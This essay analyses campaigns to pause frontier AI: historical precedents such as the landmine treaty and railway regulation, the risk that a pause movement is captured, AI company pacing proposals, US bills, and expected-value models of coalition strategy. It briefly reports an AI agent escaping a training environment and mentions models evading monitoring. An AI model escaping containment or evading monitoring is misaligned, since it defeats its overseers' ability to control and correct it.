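Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. One made artificial limbs for people injured by mines, another cleared minefields, and a third represented American veterans of the Vietnam War. Human rights groups joined because mines harm children as well as soldiers, and aid agencies joined because mines kept farmers off their land. By 1997 the campaign had more than 1,000 member organisations. Despite their different reasons, they all wanted governments to stop using, making, stockpiling and selling antipersonnel mines, and to pay for mine clearance and survivors' care.

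The United Nations talks on landmines worked by consensus, so any government could block a ban, and in 1996 the talks produced only new restrictions. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited every government that wanted a complete ban to sign one in Ottawa by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft. Governments that disagreed could stay away but could no longer block a ban, so its supporters controlled the agenda.

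Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 to draft a treaty banning landmines, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years and a definition that would let it keep some of its mines. The campaigners opposed all exceptions and loopholes, and the other governments refused the American requests. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States did not.

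The treaty covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". An earlier United Nations text had said "primarily designed", which could have let a government keep a mine by claiming it had another main purpose. Campaigners persuaded the negotiators to drop the extra word. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remained legal, which disappointed some campaign members, particularly in Germany. Each country has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its minefields, though it can ask for more time to clear them. The ban has no end date. No international agency enforces it, so the campaign publishes a yearly report on whether governments are complying.

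The text of the Mine Ban Treaty included nearly everything campaigners had asked for. More than 160 countries joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other abandoned explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, then rose again because of new wars. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. In 2025 and 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

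The landmine campaigners also had an easier task than opponents of nuclear weapons or AI. Most armies could do without antipersonnel mines, which are cheap and of limited military value. The ban could work without the great powers because a country that removes its mines protects its own people whatever others do. A pause on frontier AI that left out the United States and China would not cover the companies that build nearly all the most capable systems.

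### Why the outcomes differed

| Halt | What the winning text left open | Who settled the details | When it was due to end | Did members want the same final result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The meaning of "intoxicating" | The Anti-Saloon League and Congress | No end date | No, some wanted to keep beer and wine |
| German moratorium | Whether the reactors would restart | Merkel's government and parliament | After three months | Yes on closing reactors, less so on what should replace them |
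| House freeze resolution | When and how to freeze | US and Soviet negotiators, if they ever agreed | If reductions did not follow in time | No, some wanted abolition and others wanted talks |
| Landmine treaty | Little | Governments, with campaigners taking part | No end date | Mostly |

A precise text helped coalition members only when they saw it before committing themselves. The Volstead Act was as precise as the landmine treaty, but Congress wrote it after supporters of the Prohibition amendment had cast their votes. Landmine campaigners could read and criticise drafts of the definition before any government signed.

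A more precise demand can also reduce support. The Freeze campaign lost support when it asked Congress to cut off funding, because its earlier, vague demand had hidden a disagreement. Landmine campaigners lost American participation by insisting on a strict treaty text, but their coalition held together because few members wanted the exceptions that the United States requested.

How long these bans lasted depended less on their end dates than on the politics around them. Germany's moratorium was due to expire after three months but led to permanent closures, while Prohibition had no end date and lasted less than 14 years. People who fear that an AI pause would become permanent can cite the German reactors and the 1992 halt in nuclear testing, but in both cases supporters of a permanent end had organised for decades and could win another vote when the temporary halt ran out.

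Four campaigns are too few to show how much each factor matters, but the coalitions that satisfied most of their members had either agreed on the final result in advance, like the landmine campaigners, or left the choice to each state, like the repeal coalition. AI campaigners could not easily copy the repeal coalition, because a company could move its training to a state or country that allowed it.

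A halt would also be harder to define for AI than for any of these campaigns. A drink with 0.5% alcohol is as strong today as it was in 1919, and a mine that explodes when someone steps on it is easy to recognise. A law on frontier AI might instead limit how much computation companies use to train a system, as a rough measure of how capable it will be. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a threshold to decide which models need extra safety measures.

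But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. If the amount they need fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a company could stay within the limit and still train a system that would have required nine times the permitted computation when the law passed. To keep the same systems off the market, officials would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level, which could also start to restrict ordinary research and business software.

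A limit on what a system can do would be hard to apply before training. Whatever kind of limit was chosen, someone would have to keep revising its definition for as long as the pause lasted. Each revision would reopen the question of what the ban should cover, which divided supporters of Prohibition in 1919. People worried about extinction might accept a limit that spared most current products, while people worried about their jobs might want those products covered.

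## How could a campaign to pause AI end in something else?

Anyone who organises public anger about AI creates a political force that other people may learn to use. In 2026 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at MIRI, relayed a blunt version of this worry from a private group chat to the leaders of PauseAI. According to this argument, campaigners for a global halt are gathering a large amount of political will, but few of them are skilled politicians, so more skilled politicians will take control of it, and the campaigners have no special reason to expect those people to share their aims.

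A campaign can be taken over without its members changing their minds. Many supporters would not distinguish between a treaty that halts everyone and a rule that restrains only some companies, so a clever leader could lead them to an outcome they didn't choose but don't much mind. In Benson-Tilsen's example, AI companies set up a body for self-regulation and win it a seat on the panel that decides which research is safe. The panel forbids everyone else's research, while the companies continue their own and call it safety work. A treaty could contain the same exception, which would leave the danger in place and the companies stronger than before.

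Leicht reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by looking at what such movements demand. Useful safety policy changes with the technology, so a movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, or on a training limit of 10²⁵ operations would already have had an unworkable demand. Policy experts can replace a demand quickly, but volunteers who joined because of it may feel betrayed if it changes.

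The results of AI safety policy are also hard to measure. Road safety campaigners can count deaths to decide when to move on from seatbelts to speed limits, but nobody can directly observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Some apparent wins might even do harm, for example if a company stops selling its best models but keeps using them internally. Leicht expects related but more popular causes, such as hostility to big companies or concern for the environment, to take over a movement that cannot measure its progress. Politicians could then satisfy the public demand for AI regulation with rules that hardly affect the risk.

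PauseAI's supporters replied that Benson-Tilsen's argument leaves out a comparison with doing nothing, since a few protected companies might race less than many unregulated ones. Benson-Tilsen said that giving AI companies more power, or leaving China alone in the lead, could be worse than doing nothing. One supporter agreed that either outcome would make good regulation harder to win, but said this matters only if somebody would otherwise try to win it. Someone in the group chat preferred quiet diplomacy, which would be harder for outsiders to take over.

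Another reply was that anger about AI is growing anyway, so if PauseAI didn't organise it, somebody else would. PauseAI has rules meant to prevent a takeover of the campaign, and one of its Australian directors described members noticing a risk early. When a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investors, a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them as greenwash. Benson-Tilsen still supports campaigning for a halt because he does not think a takeover is likely or harmful enough to outweigh the benefits.

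### The railway precedent

Benson-Tilsen's historical example is the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways. Farmers and merchants had complained for years that railways charged more for short journeys than for long ones on which they faced competition, and gave secret discounts to favoured customers. The law that created the ICC banned these discounts and required "reasonable and just" rates.

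The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railways were the most important supporters of federal regulation. Price wars were hurting them and their private agreements to keep prices up kept collapsing, so they hoped a government agency would hold prices steady. On this view, farmers' anger helped bring about a policy that the railways wanted. Some evidence fits this view. The economist Paul MacAvoy found that railways carrying grain east from Chicago kept to their agreed rates more reliably in the first years after 1887. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the ICC. Olney wrote that it satisfied the public while supervising the companies mostly in name, and that with age it would lean towards "the business and railroad view of things".

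Kolko's critics point out that the 1887 law banned pooling, in which competing railways share out traffic or revenue, although many railway managers had wanted Congress to legalize it. The historian Edward Purcell found that merchants and other customers had pressed for the law, and that railway managers disagreed about it. After Congress gave the ICC real power over rates in 1906, the agency refused increases the railways badly wanted, which an agency under their control would have been unlikely to do. The historian Albro Martin, who documented these refusals, blamed the ICC for depriving the railways of investment.

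The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) does seem to have later come to favour the industry it regulated. Congress put trucking under its control in 1935, and for decades the agency protected railways and established trucking companies from new competitors. Congress removed most of these protections in 1980 and abolished the ICC in 1995.

The dispute over timing matters for AI. If an agency takes forty years to come to favour the industry it regulates, a pause of five or ten years could end before this does much damage. If Kolko is right that industry shaped the law from the beginning, campaigners have to worry most about the first draft of the law. The critics have the stronger argument about the 1887 law, so the ICC is better evidence of slow capture than of the quick takeover that Benson-Tilsen described.

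### Six possible diversions

| Diversion | Who would gain | Members most likely to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that suit the leading AI companies | Those companies | People worried about extinction who would take any slowdown |
| Voluntary promises | Companies, and politicians who want credit | Few organised groups, but perhaps much of the public |
| Limits on data centres alone | Neighbours, and owners of existing data centres | Local opponents and part of the progressive left |
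| A halt that binds only one country | Companies in other countries | Populists on the right, if the halt binds China |
| A pause that never ends | People who never want superintelligence | Stop AI and some religious groups |
| Loss of support after violence | Opponents of regulation | None |

The last column is a judgement based on what each group has asked for. Nobody has surveyed the members about these outcomes.

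### Rules that suit the leading companies

The leading companies have begun to propose limits of their own. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

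The AI companies' language is close to the coalition's. Most signatories of the Pro-Human Declaration could endorse the title of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but the document also calls continuing to build smarter AI "imperative". The main difference is that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would forbid development until scientists and the public agree to it, while OpenAI's plan would allow development up to each limit. If the companies set the first limit well above their current models, nothing would change for some time.

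OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed shared measures but pointed out that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same pretraining score, but Anthropic rates their overall ability at 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a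 better pretraining score than o3 but an ability rating of 137, compared with o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model.

Kaplan also warns that companies could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. He would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A coalition that demanded only "a limit on AI" could therefore win a limit that misses much of what makes models capable, and few of its members would notice.

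Anthropic wants a slowdown but opposes a pause. In September, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because its benefits are so large. Amodei proposed a law that would include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits on AI that improves AI.

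As a small first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

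A 14-day wait per model generation is far too short for people who want a full stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough for self-improvement to run its course. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months on the same assumption.

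Some sceptics see a commercial motive. Scientific American describes the view that Anthropic's warnings draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing towards it. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that favour itself. But a common limit on capability would not by itself protect the leading companies, because it would hold them back while weaker rivals caught up. The leading companies would gain more from paperwork that small companies could not afford, or from a seat on the body that grants exemptions.

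By early December 2026, nobody had enacted a capability limit that exempted the leading companies. The clearest proposal on company size, a July bill called the FRONTIER Act, would instead put the heaviest duties on the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

### Voluntary promises

The event that most resembles Benson-Tilsen's example is the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, two weeks after the Pro-Human Assembly. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page text calls for four kinds of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies'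 "self-policing".

According to Basu, the accord made self-regulation Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord allows for later laws. Unlike the body in Benson-Tilsen's example, the signatories gained no power to forbid anyone else's research.

A symbolic measure can weaken a campaign if supporters stop campaigning because they believe they have won. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in the 1960s that governments often calm the public with the appearance of regulation while organised interests keep the practical benefits. Campaigning on AI had not stopped by December. Consumer groups sued the companies six weeks after the accord, PauseAI held a march in November and members of Congress proposed stronger bills. The accord may still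 have reduced the pressure on the White House, but there is no good way to measure this.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and asked Congress to write the new term into law. If Congress did, a prohibition on "superintelligence" could sound as if it covered everything from chatbots to spam filters. The coalition would have to explain its main demand again or find another word for it.

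### Limits on data centres

Restrictions on data centres are popular and easy to see, which makes them a likely substitute for a pause. Many counties and towns have temporarily halted construction. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Such a law would give residents who worry about noise, water and electricity bills most of what they want, but a company could still build in another state and train the same model there.

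A national moratorium on building data centres would slow frontier AI more, but existing ones could still become more powerful. Suppose the owner of a data centre with a fixed electricity supply replaces its chips after two years with new ones that do twice as much computation per unit of electricity. If the computation needed to train a given system also falls by two-thirds each year, the data centre can then train a system that would have needed 18 times its original capacity. Companies that already own large data centres would also have less to fear from new competitors.

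Bernie Sanders's example suggests that a campaign about data centres can lead towards a pause as well as away from one. In late 2025, he called for a national moratorium on building them. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. By September, he was sponsoring the bill with Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI itself. This is the opposite of what Leicht feared, but Sanders is only one senator, and state lawmakers have given far more attention to data centres than to a pause on training.

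### A halt for one country

People disagree about which country's AI a halt should slow. People in Benson-Tilsen's group chat worried that enemies of the United States might use the movement to hold back American companies and leave China in the lead. Steve Bannon wants to keep American technology from China, and Amodei wants talks with China on safety while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. Someone in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the two positions together would slow China's AI and only cap the pace of America's.

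A country could pause AI development without losing its lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability appears within one jurisdiction, and suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. If American companies were nine months ahead, they would still be three months ahead after a six-month pause. After a one-year pause, they would be three months behind, assuming that their rivals neither slowed down nor depended on copying them. The case for pausing alone depends on the size of the lead and on whether negotiators use the pause to reach an agreement.

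Neither the United States nor China had paused frontier AI by early December 2026. The two countries had agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and the White House had encouraged further cooperation. The American export controls already in force began in 2022, before the first open letter calling for a pause, so they are not an example of the pause movement being diverted into something else.

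### A pause that never ends

Some critics worry that a pause would go too far. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that a pause could become indefinite, much as fear and regulation held back nuclear power for decades in some countries. He also argued that enforcement would have to become more intrusive over time, because better chips and training methods would let smaller groups build dangerous systems. Governments might then have to closely monitor computing worldwide. People would also lose medical and economic benefits during the pause.

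A simple calculation shows how a pause can be too long even for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous. Suppose building superintelligence today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research during a pause would halve that chance every ten years. If all went well, superintelligence would protect everyone then alive from disease and ageing. Until it was built, about 0.75% of the people alive today would die each year, roughly the present death rate.

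| Length of pause | People alive today who survive the pause | Chance of catastrophe afterwards | Share expected to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 years | 93% | 10% | 83% |
| 25 years | 83% | 3.5% | 80% |
| 50 years | 69% | 0.6% | 68% |

Under these assumptions, the best pause lasts about ten years, and a pause of more than about 25 years is worse than none. Other assumptions give very different answers. Counting future generations would justify a much longer pause, since extinction would prevent all of them from living. Doubting that superintelligence could cure ageing would also justify a much longer pause. If research during the pause did nothing to reduce the danger, people alive today would gain only the years they lived while waiting.

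A permanent halt would satisfy coalition members who think it is wrong to build superintelligence, but disappoint those who joined to buy time for research. About 30% of Americans said in 2025 that superintelligence should never be built. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power became permanent, but reactors were expensive to restart and had well-organised opponents, while AI companies and their investors would have strong reasons to fight for an end to a pause.

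Those incentives make an early end at least as plausible as an endless pause. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. By November, OpenAI was releasing new models again. That halt was voluntary and narrow, so it is weak evidence about a pause required by law, but nothing observed so far suggests that a pause would be impossible to end.

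### Loss of support after violence

In April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect who had been a member of PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, and Altman asked people to use calmer language about AI.

Violence can turn the public against a cause. In a study of American protests during the 1960s, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that white voters near nonviolent civil rights protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent protests moved towards the Republicans. Leicht cites research finding that radical environmental groups can help moderate ones, as long as the public can tell them apart. He doubts that the public could tell AI groups apart, because few people know the organisations and some share the same funders. Someone who has heard of only one group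 that wants to stop AI may well blame that group for an attack by a person unconnected to it.

By December, the attack had done no obvious lasting damage to support for the movement. In June, most voters still preferred a conditional ban to no regulation, and in September most supported the Sanders–Casar bill. London protests drew about 300 people in February and about 1,000 in November. These figures don't rule out an effect, because new AI incidents were alarming the public at the same time, and support might have grown faster without the attack. An attack that killed someone could have a much larger effect.

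### The bills in Congress

Bills are better evidence of diversion than speeches, because anyone can compare them with what campaigners asked for. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

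| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | Commerce Secretary can block a model | Every advanced model needs approval | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
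| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Regulator may require them | Not directly | Not directly |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

None of these bills would enact the coalition's main demand, a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act comes closest. Its regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Pro-Human Declaration calls for a similar ban on systems designed to improve themselves. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people, another of the Declaration's aims. But officials would judge safety, and the Act has no separate test of public support. The three bills would give unions and artists little help with wages or copyright.

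Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the main rules would start around December 2028, after the 2028 presidential election. People who expect dangerous systems within two years would see that delay as a serious defeat, though many of their allies might call the law a success.

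#### Compromise or capture?

In a compromise, coalition members knowingly give something up to get part of what they want, whereas capture serves somebody else's aims. The two can produce similar laws. The SAFE AI Act looks more like a compromise that some companies can accept than like capture, even though it overlaps with Amodei's proposals on evaluators and pacing and would let Anthropic keep training models. Many people worried about extinction also want the measures on evaluators and pacing, and a bill with government evaluators and strict liability would impose real burdens on the companies.

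The clearest attempt to redirect the demand for federal action was the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft combined federal oversight with a three-year override of state laws. Public concern about dangerous AI would therefore have helped to pass a policy that many in the industry had wanted since 2025 and much of the coalition had fought. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would cancel so many state laws. Supporters of one national standard could sincerely want both parts, so the drafters did not necessarily combine them in bad faith.

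Opponents of the override then made progress. The July version, the first FRONTIER Act, would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients. Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had not formally joined it by December, although Trahan was still talking to him. The coalition may therefore have gained a better bill but lost a Republican vote.

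The freedom the SAFE AI Act would give its regulator could still matter more than any of these changes. Under the same law, a regulator could set strict limits on the growth of capabilities or none at all, depending on whether they wanted to slow frontier AI or leave the companies alone. Olney expected the railway commission to become friendlier to the industry over time. An AI regulator could do the same, and campaigners who had disbanded after the vote would be in a poor position to object.

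## Should someone who wants a pause support a broad movement?

A person choosing between campaigns can compare their expected values, which are each campaign's chance of winning multiplied by the average value of what it would win. A broad movement usually has a better chance of winning than a narrow one, but its wins are usually worth less, so the choice depends on the size of both effects.

### A worked example

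The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the pause a supporter wants is worth 100 to her. Losing is worth 0, and so is an empty win, such as a law that companies can ignore, because development continues either way. A captured win is worth −50, because it leaves her worse off than no law at all.

| | Narrow campaign | Broad campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 5% | 20% |
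| Intended pause, if it wins | 80% | 35% |
| Empty win, if it wins | 15% | 40% |
| Captured win, if it wins | 5% | 25% |
| Average value of a win | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Expected value | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 28 |

For the narrow campaign, an 80% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of −50 give an average of 77.5, and 5% of that is 3.9. The broad campaign's average is slightly higher, at 4.5, with a wider spread of results.

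The broad campaign's lead depends on how bad capture would be. Overall, the broad campaign has a 7% chance of producing the intended pause, compared with 4% for the narrow one, but it also has a 5% chance of ending in capture, compared with 0.25%. If capture is scored at −50, the broad campaign has the higher expected value. At −100, the narrow campaign does, by 3.75 to 2.0. The two are equal when capture is scored at about −63.

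The comparison also depends on the value of an empty win, because a symbolic law could do harm by persuading the public that the government has dealt with the problem. If an empty win is valued at only −10, the narrow campaign leads by 3.8 to 3.7.

The example also generously assumes that the broad campaign is four times as likely to win as the narrow one. It must be at least 3.4 times as likely to win (77.5 ÷ 22.5) to be the better choice. In the elections that Feldman and McCoy studied, full opposition coalitions won only about 2.2 times as often as oppositions that made no alliance. The ratio could be higher for a pause, because a narrow campaign has a very low chance of winning to begin with, but the evidence that breadth helps does not show an effect this large.

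The harm a captured win could do depends on how likely humanity seems to survive without a pause. Suppose someone puts that chance at 5%, and at 55% with a pause. Even a captured win that removed all remaining hope would then do only a tenth as much harm as a pause would do good. It would score −10 on the example's scale, and the broad campaign would beat the narrow one by 6.5 to 4.0. Someone else might put the chance of survival at 90% without a pause and 95% with one. If a captured win would lower it to 85%, that outcome scores −100, and the narrow campaign is better. Two people who agree about politics can therefore disagree about coalitions because one is more pessimistic about surviving AI without a pause.

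### When the spread matters

A supporter who cares only about the average can ignore the standard deviation. A risk-averse supporter gives losses more weight than equal gains. If she counts every loss double, a captured win at −50 weighs as much as one at −100, and she should choose the narrow campaign. But a risk-averse person who sees continued AI development as a gamble with everyone's lives may accept an unpredictable campaign, because it could make the future as a whole less risky.

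The spread of outcomes also matters if a bad result is irreversible. Suppose any win, good or bad, settles the question permanently, while a campaign that loses can try again with the same odds.

| Attempts available | Narrow campaign | Broad campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 15.1 |

The narrow campaign does better when there are more attempts, because the broad one is likely to lock in a poor result before it can achieve a better one. People who expect dangerous AI within two years may get only one attempt, so they have a reason to prefer breadth. Breadth is also more attractive if legislators can repeal a bad law, because capture then does less harm and the campaigners get another try. The American evidence on this is mixed, since Prohibition lasted less than 14 years while the railway commission protected established companies for decades.

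### If the anger grows anyway

So far, we have assigned a value of 0 to staying out of the broad movement. This assumes the movement won't exist unless people who want a pause help build it, which looks doubtful. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an NBC survey in which 26% of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46% had a negative one. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British branch says it expects its growth to come more from progress in AI than from persuasion. An activist's post, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, argues that the populist movement "is happening regardless" and that reformers can only affect its direction.

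Suppose this is right, and a broad movement will form and win 20% of the time whatever pause supporters do. Without them, 20% of its wins would be the intended pause, 40% would be empty and 40% would be captured. If a captured win is worth −100, the movement's expected value is −4. Pause supporters who run their narrow campaign alongside it add 3.75, for a total of about −0.25 (ignoring the small chance that both win). If they instead join the broad movement and improve its split to the original 35/40/25, the total is 2.0. Joining is now better, even with capture valued at −100, which favoured the narrow campaign before.

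This works only if joining changes the movement's direction. If the newcomers raise its chance of winning from 20% to 25% but leave the split unchanged, the movement's value falls from −4 to −5. An organisation thinking of joining therefore needs to know whether it would have any say over the text of a bill or would only add to the movement's numbers.

Most individuals have little influence over either. Someone deciding whether to volunteer can ask whether a win for the movement would be good on average. In the original example it would be, as long as the harm from capture is below 140. But an hour spent on the narrow campaign does more good unless the same hour would raise the broad campaign's chance of winning by at least 3.4 times as much.

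### Small groups with small demands

Leicht wants AI safety funders to support organisations that each represent one group or work on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Others could speak for artists on copyright or for workers on jobs. Such narrow groups have little that could be diverted to other goals, and a scandal in one of them does less damage to AI safety experts than a scandal in a broad movement would.

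Leicht also worries about credibility. He thinks the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws partly because politicians believed that public opposition to it was genuine. A senator courts 5,000 activists because they indicate what many other voters think, not for their own votes. If wealthy donors turn out to have created the group, it is no longer evidence of public opinion, and politicians may start to doubt genuine opposition as well. Critics of the movement already make this kind of accusation. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI.

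None of Leicht's groups would ask for a pause, which is a problem for someone who wants one. They differ from the narrow campaign in the example, which has few members but an ambitious goal. Leicht also wrote his essay in September 2025, when supporters still had to build a movement. A year later, tens of thousands of people were joining PauseAI within days of alarming news, and that growth is hard to dismiss as the work of donors.

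In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who leads work on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, calls attitudes like Leicht's "anti-politics". McCoy expects Congress to pass laws on AI whether or not AI safety supporters take part, and expects whichever groups have organised by then to shape them.

### A wide coalition with one demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a coalition with as many members as possible and a single demand, a ban on superintelligence. Some allies have suggested a simpler message against AI in general, including AI art and robotic weapons. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the book's website, rejects this because people who disagree about art or drones can still agree about extinction. Each extra demand would drive some of them away, so "nothing should be packaged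 with the survival of humanity". Members are free to pursue other causes separately.

The precedent on that page is the Cold War. East and West each considered the other a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a different kind of threat that they shared. So they could set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on non-proliferation without settling their other disputes.

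A single demand also makes it easier to see whether a campaign has won. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes more than two dozen organisations from the left and right that asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. These groups don't have to agree on what the framework should contain, and a speech about transparency clearly wouldn't meet their demand. A clear demand doesn't guarantee success, though, because the White House can refuse.

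A ban on superintelligence offers little to people who joined because of other concerns about AI. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the effects of automated systems on society, warns against directing attention to "imagined catastrophes" and away from immediate harms. A group with this view may see a campaign for the ban alone as a distraction. Transformer also cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Extinction has rated higher in other surveys, but in those people rated each risk separately instead of ranking them.

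The Future of Life Institute has tried both narrow and broad appeals, first with its one-sentence statement on superintelligence and then with the 33 principles of the Pro-Human Declaration. The longer text gives unions and parents more reason to join, but it also makes it easier for legislators to leave out the ban on superintelligence.

### The big tent

Supporters of a broad movement would start with the problems people already have. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, asks Transformer's readers to imagine a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is telling ChatGPT. Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to that subject. McCoy regards the problems with jobs, surveillance and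 data centres as symptoms of companies being unaccountable.

In February 2026, for example, PauseAI UK organised a march in London together with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against present harms. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. The organisers had agreed on a demand beforehand, which according to PauseAI (2026) was that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause.

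The marchers had a wider range of ideas. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a musician says that a licensing scheme should allow only legitimate uses of AI. Many people talked about data centres and water, and one invited speaker hardly mentioned AI. Pull the Plug also wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Such an assembly could vote for or against a pause, so the two main organisers disagree about who should have the final say.

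Accounts of what happened afterwards also conflict. PauseAI's leaders reported that people who came because of current harms came to agree on a pause during the closing discussion. An attendee replied that each table had only listed its worries and that nobody seemed to have changed their mind. The attendee also complained that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction. If that account is right, the march showed that the two camps could march together, but not that doing so had brought their aims closer.

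For a pause, the most important argument against a broad coalition is that it may not build the public understanding that strong policies require. One AI safety researcher, responding to the plans for the London march, argued that policies strong enough to help would be radical, such as limits on how many advanced chips a private person may own. In the researcher's view, voters and politicians will accept such rules only if they understand what superintelligence could do, and talk about present harms doesn't teach them that. The researcher would feel differently if good policies were ready and politically feasible and lacked only supporters. One of the main cruxes in the debate is therefore whether the missing ingredient is supporters or understanding, since a broad coalition can supply supporters quickly but they are of limited use if people don't understand the risk.

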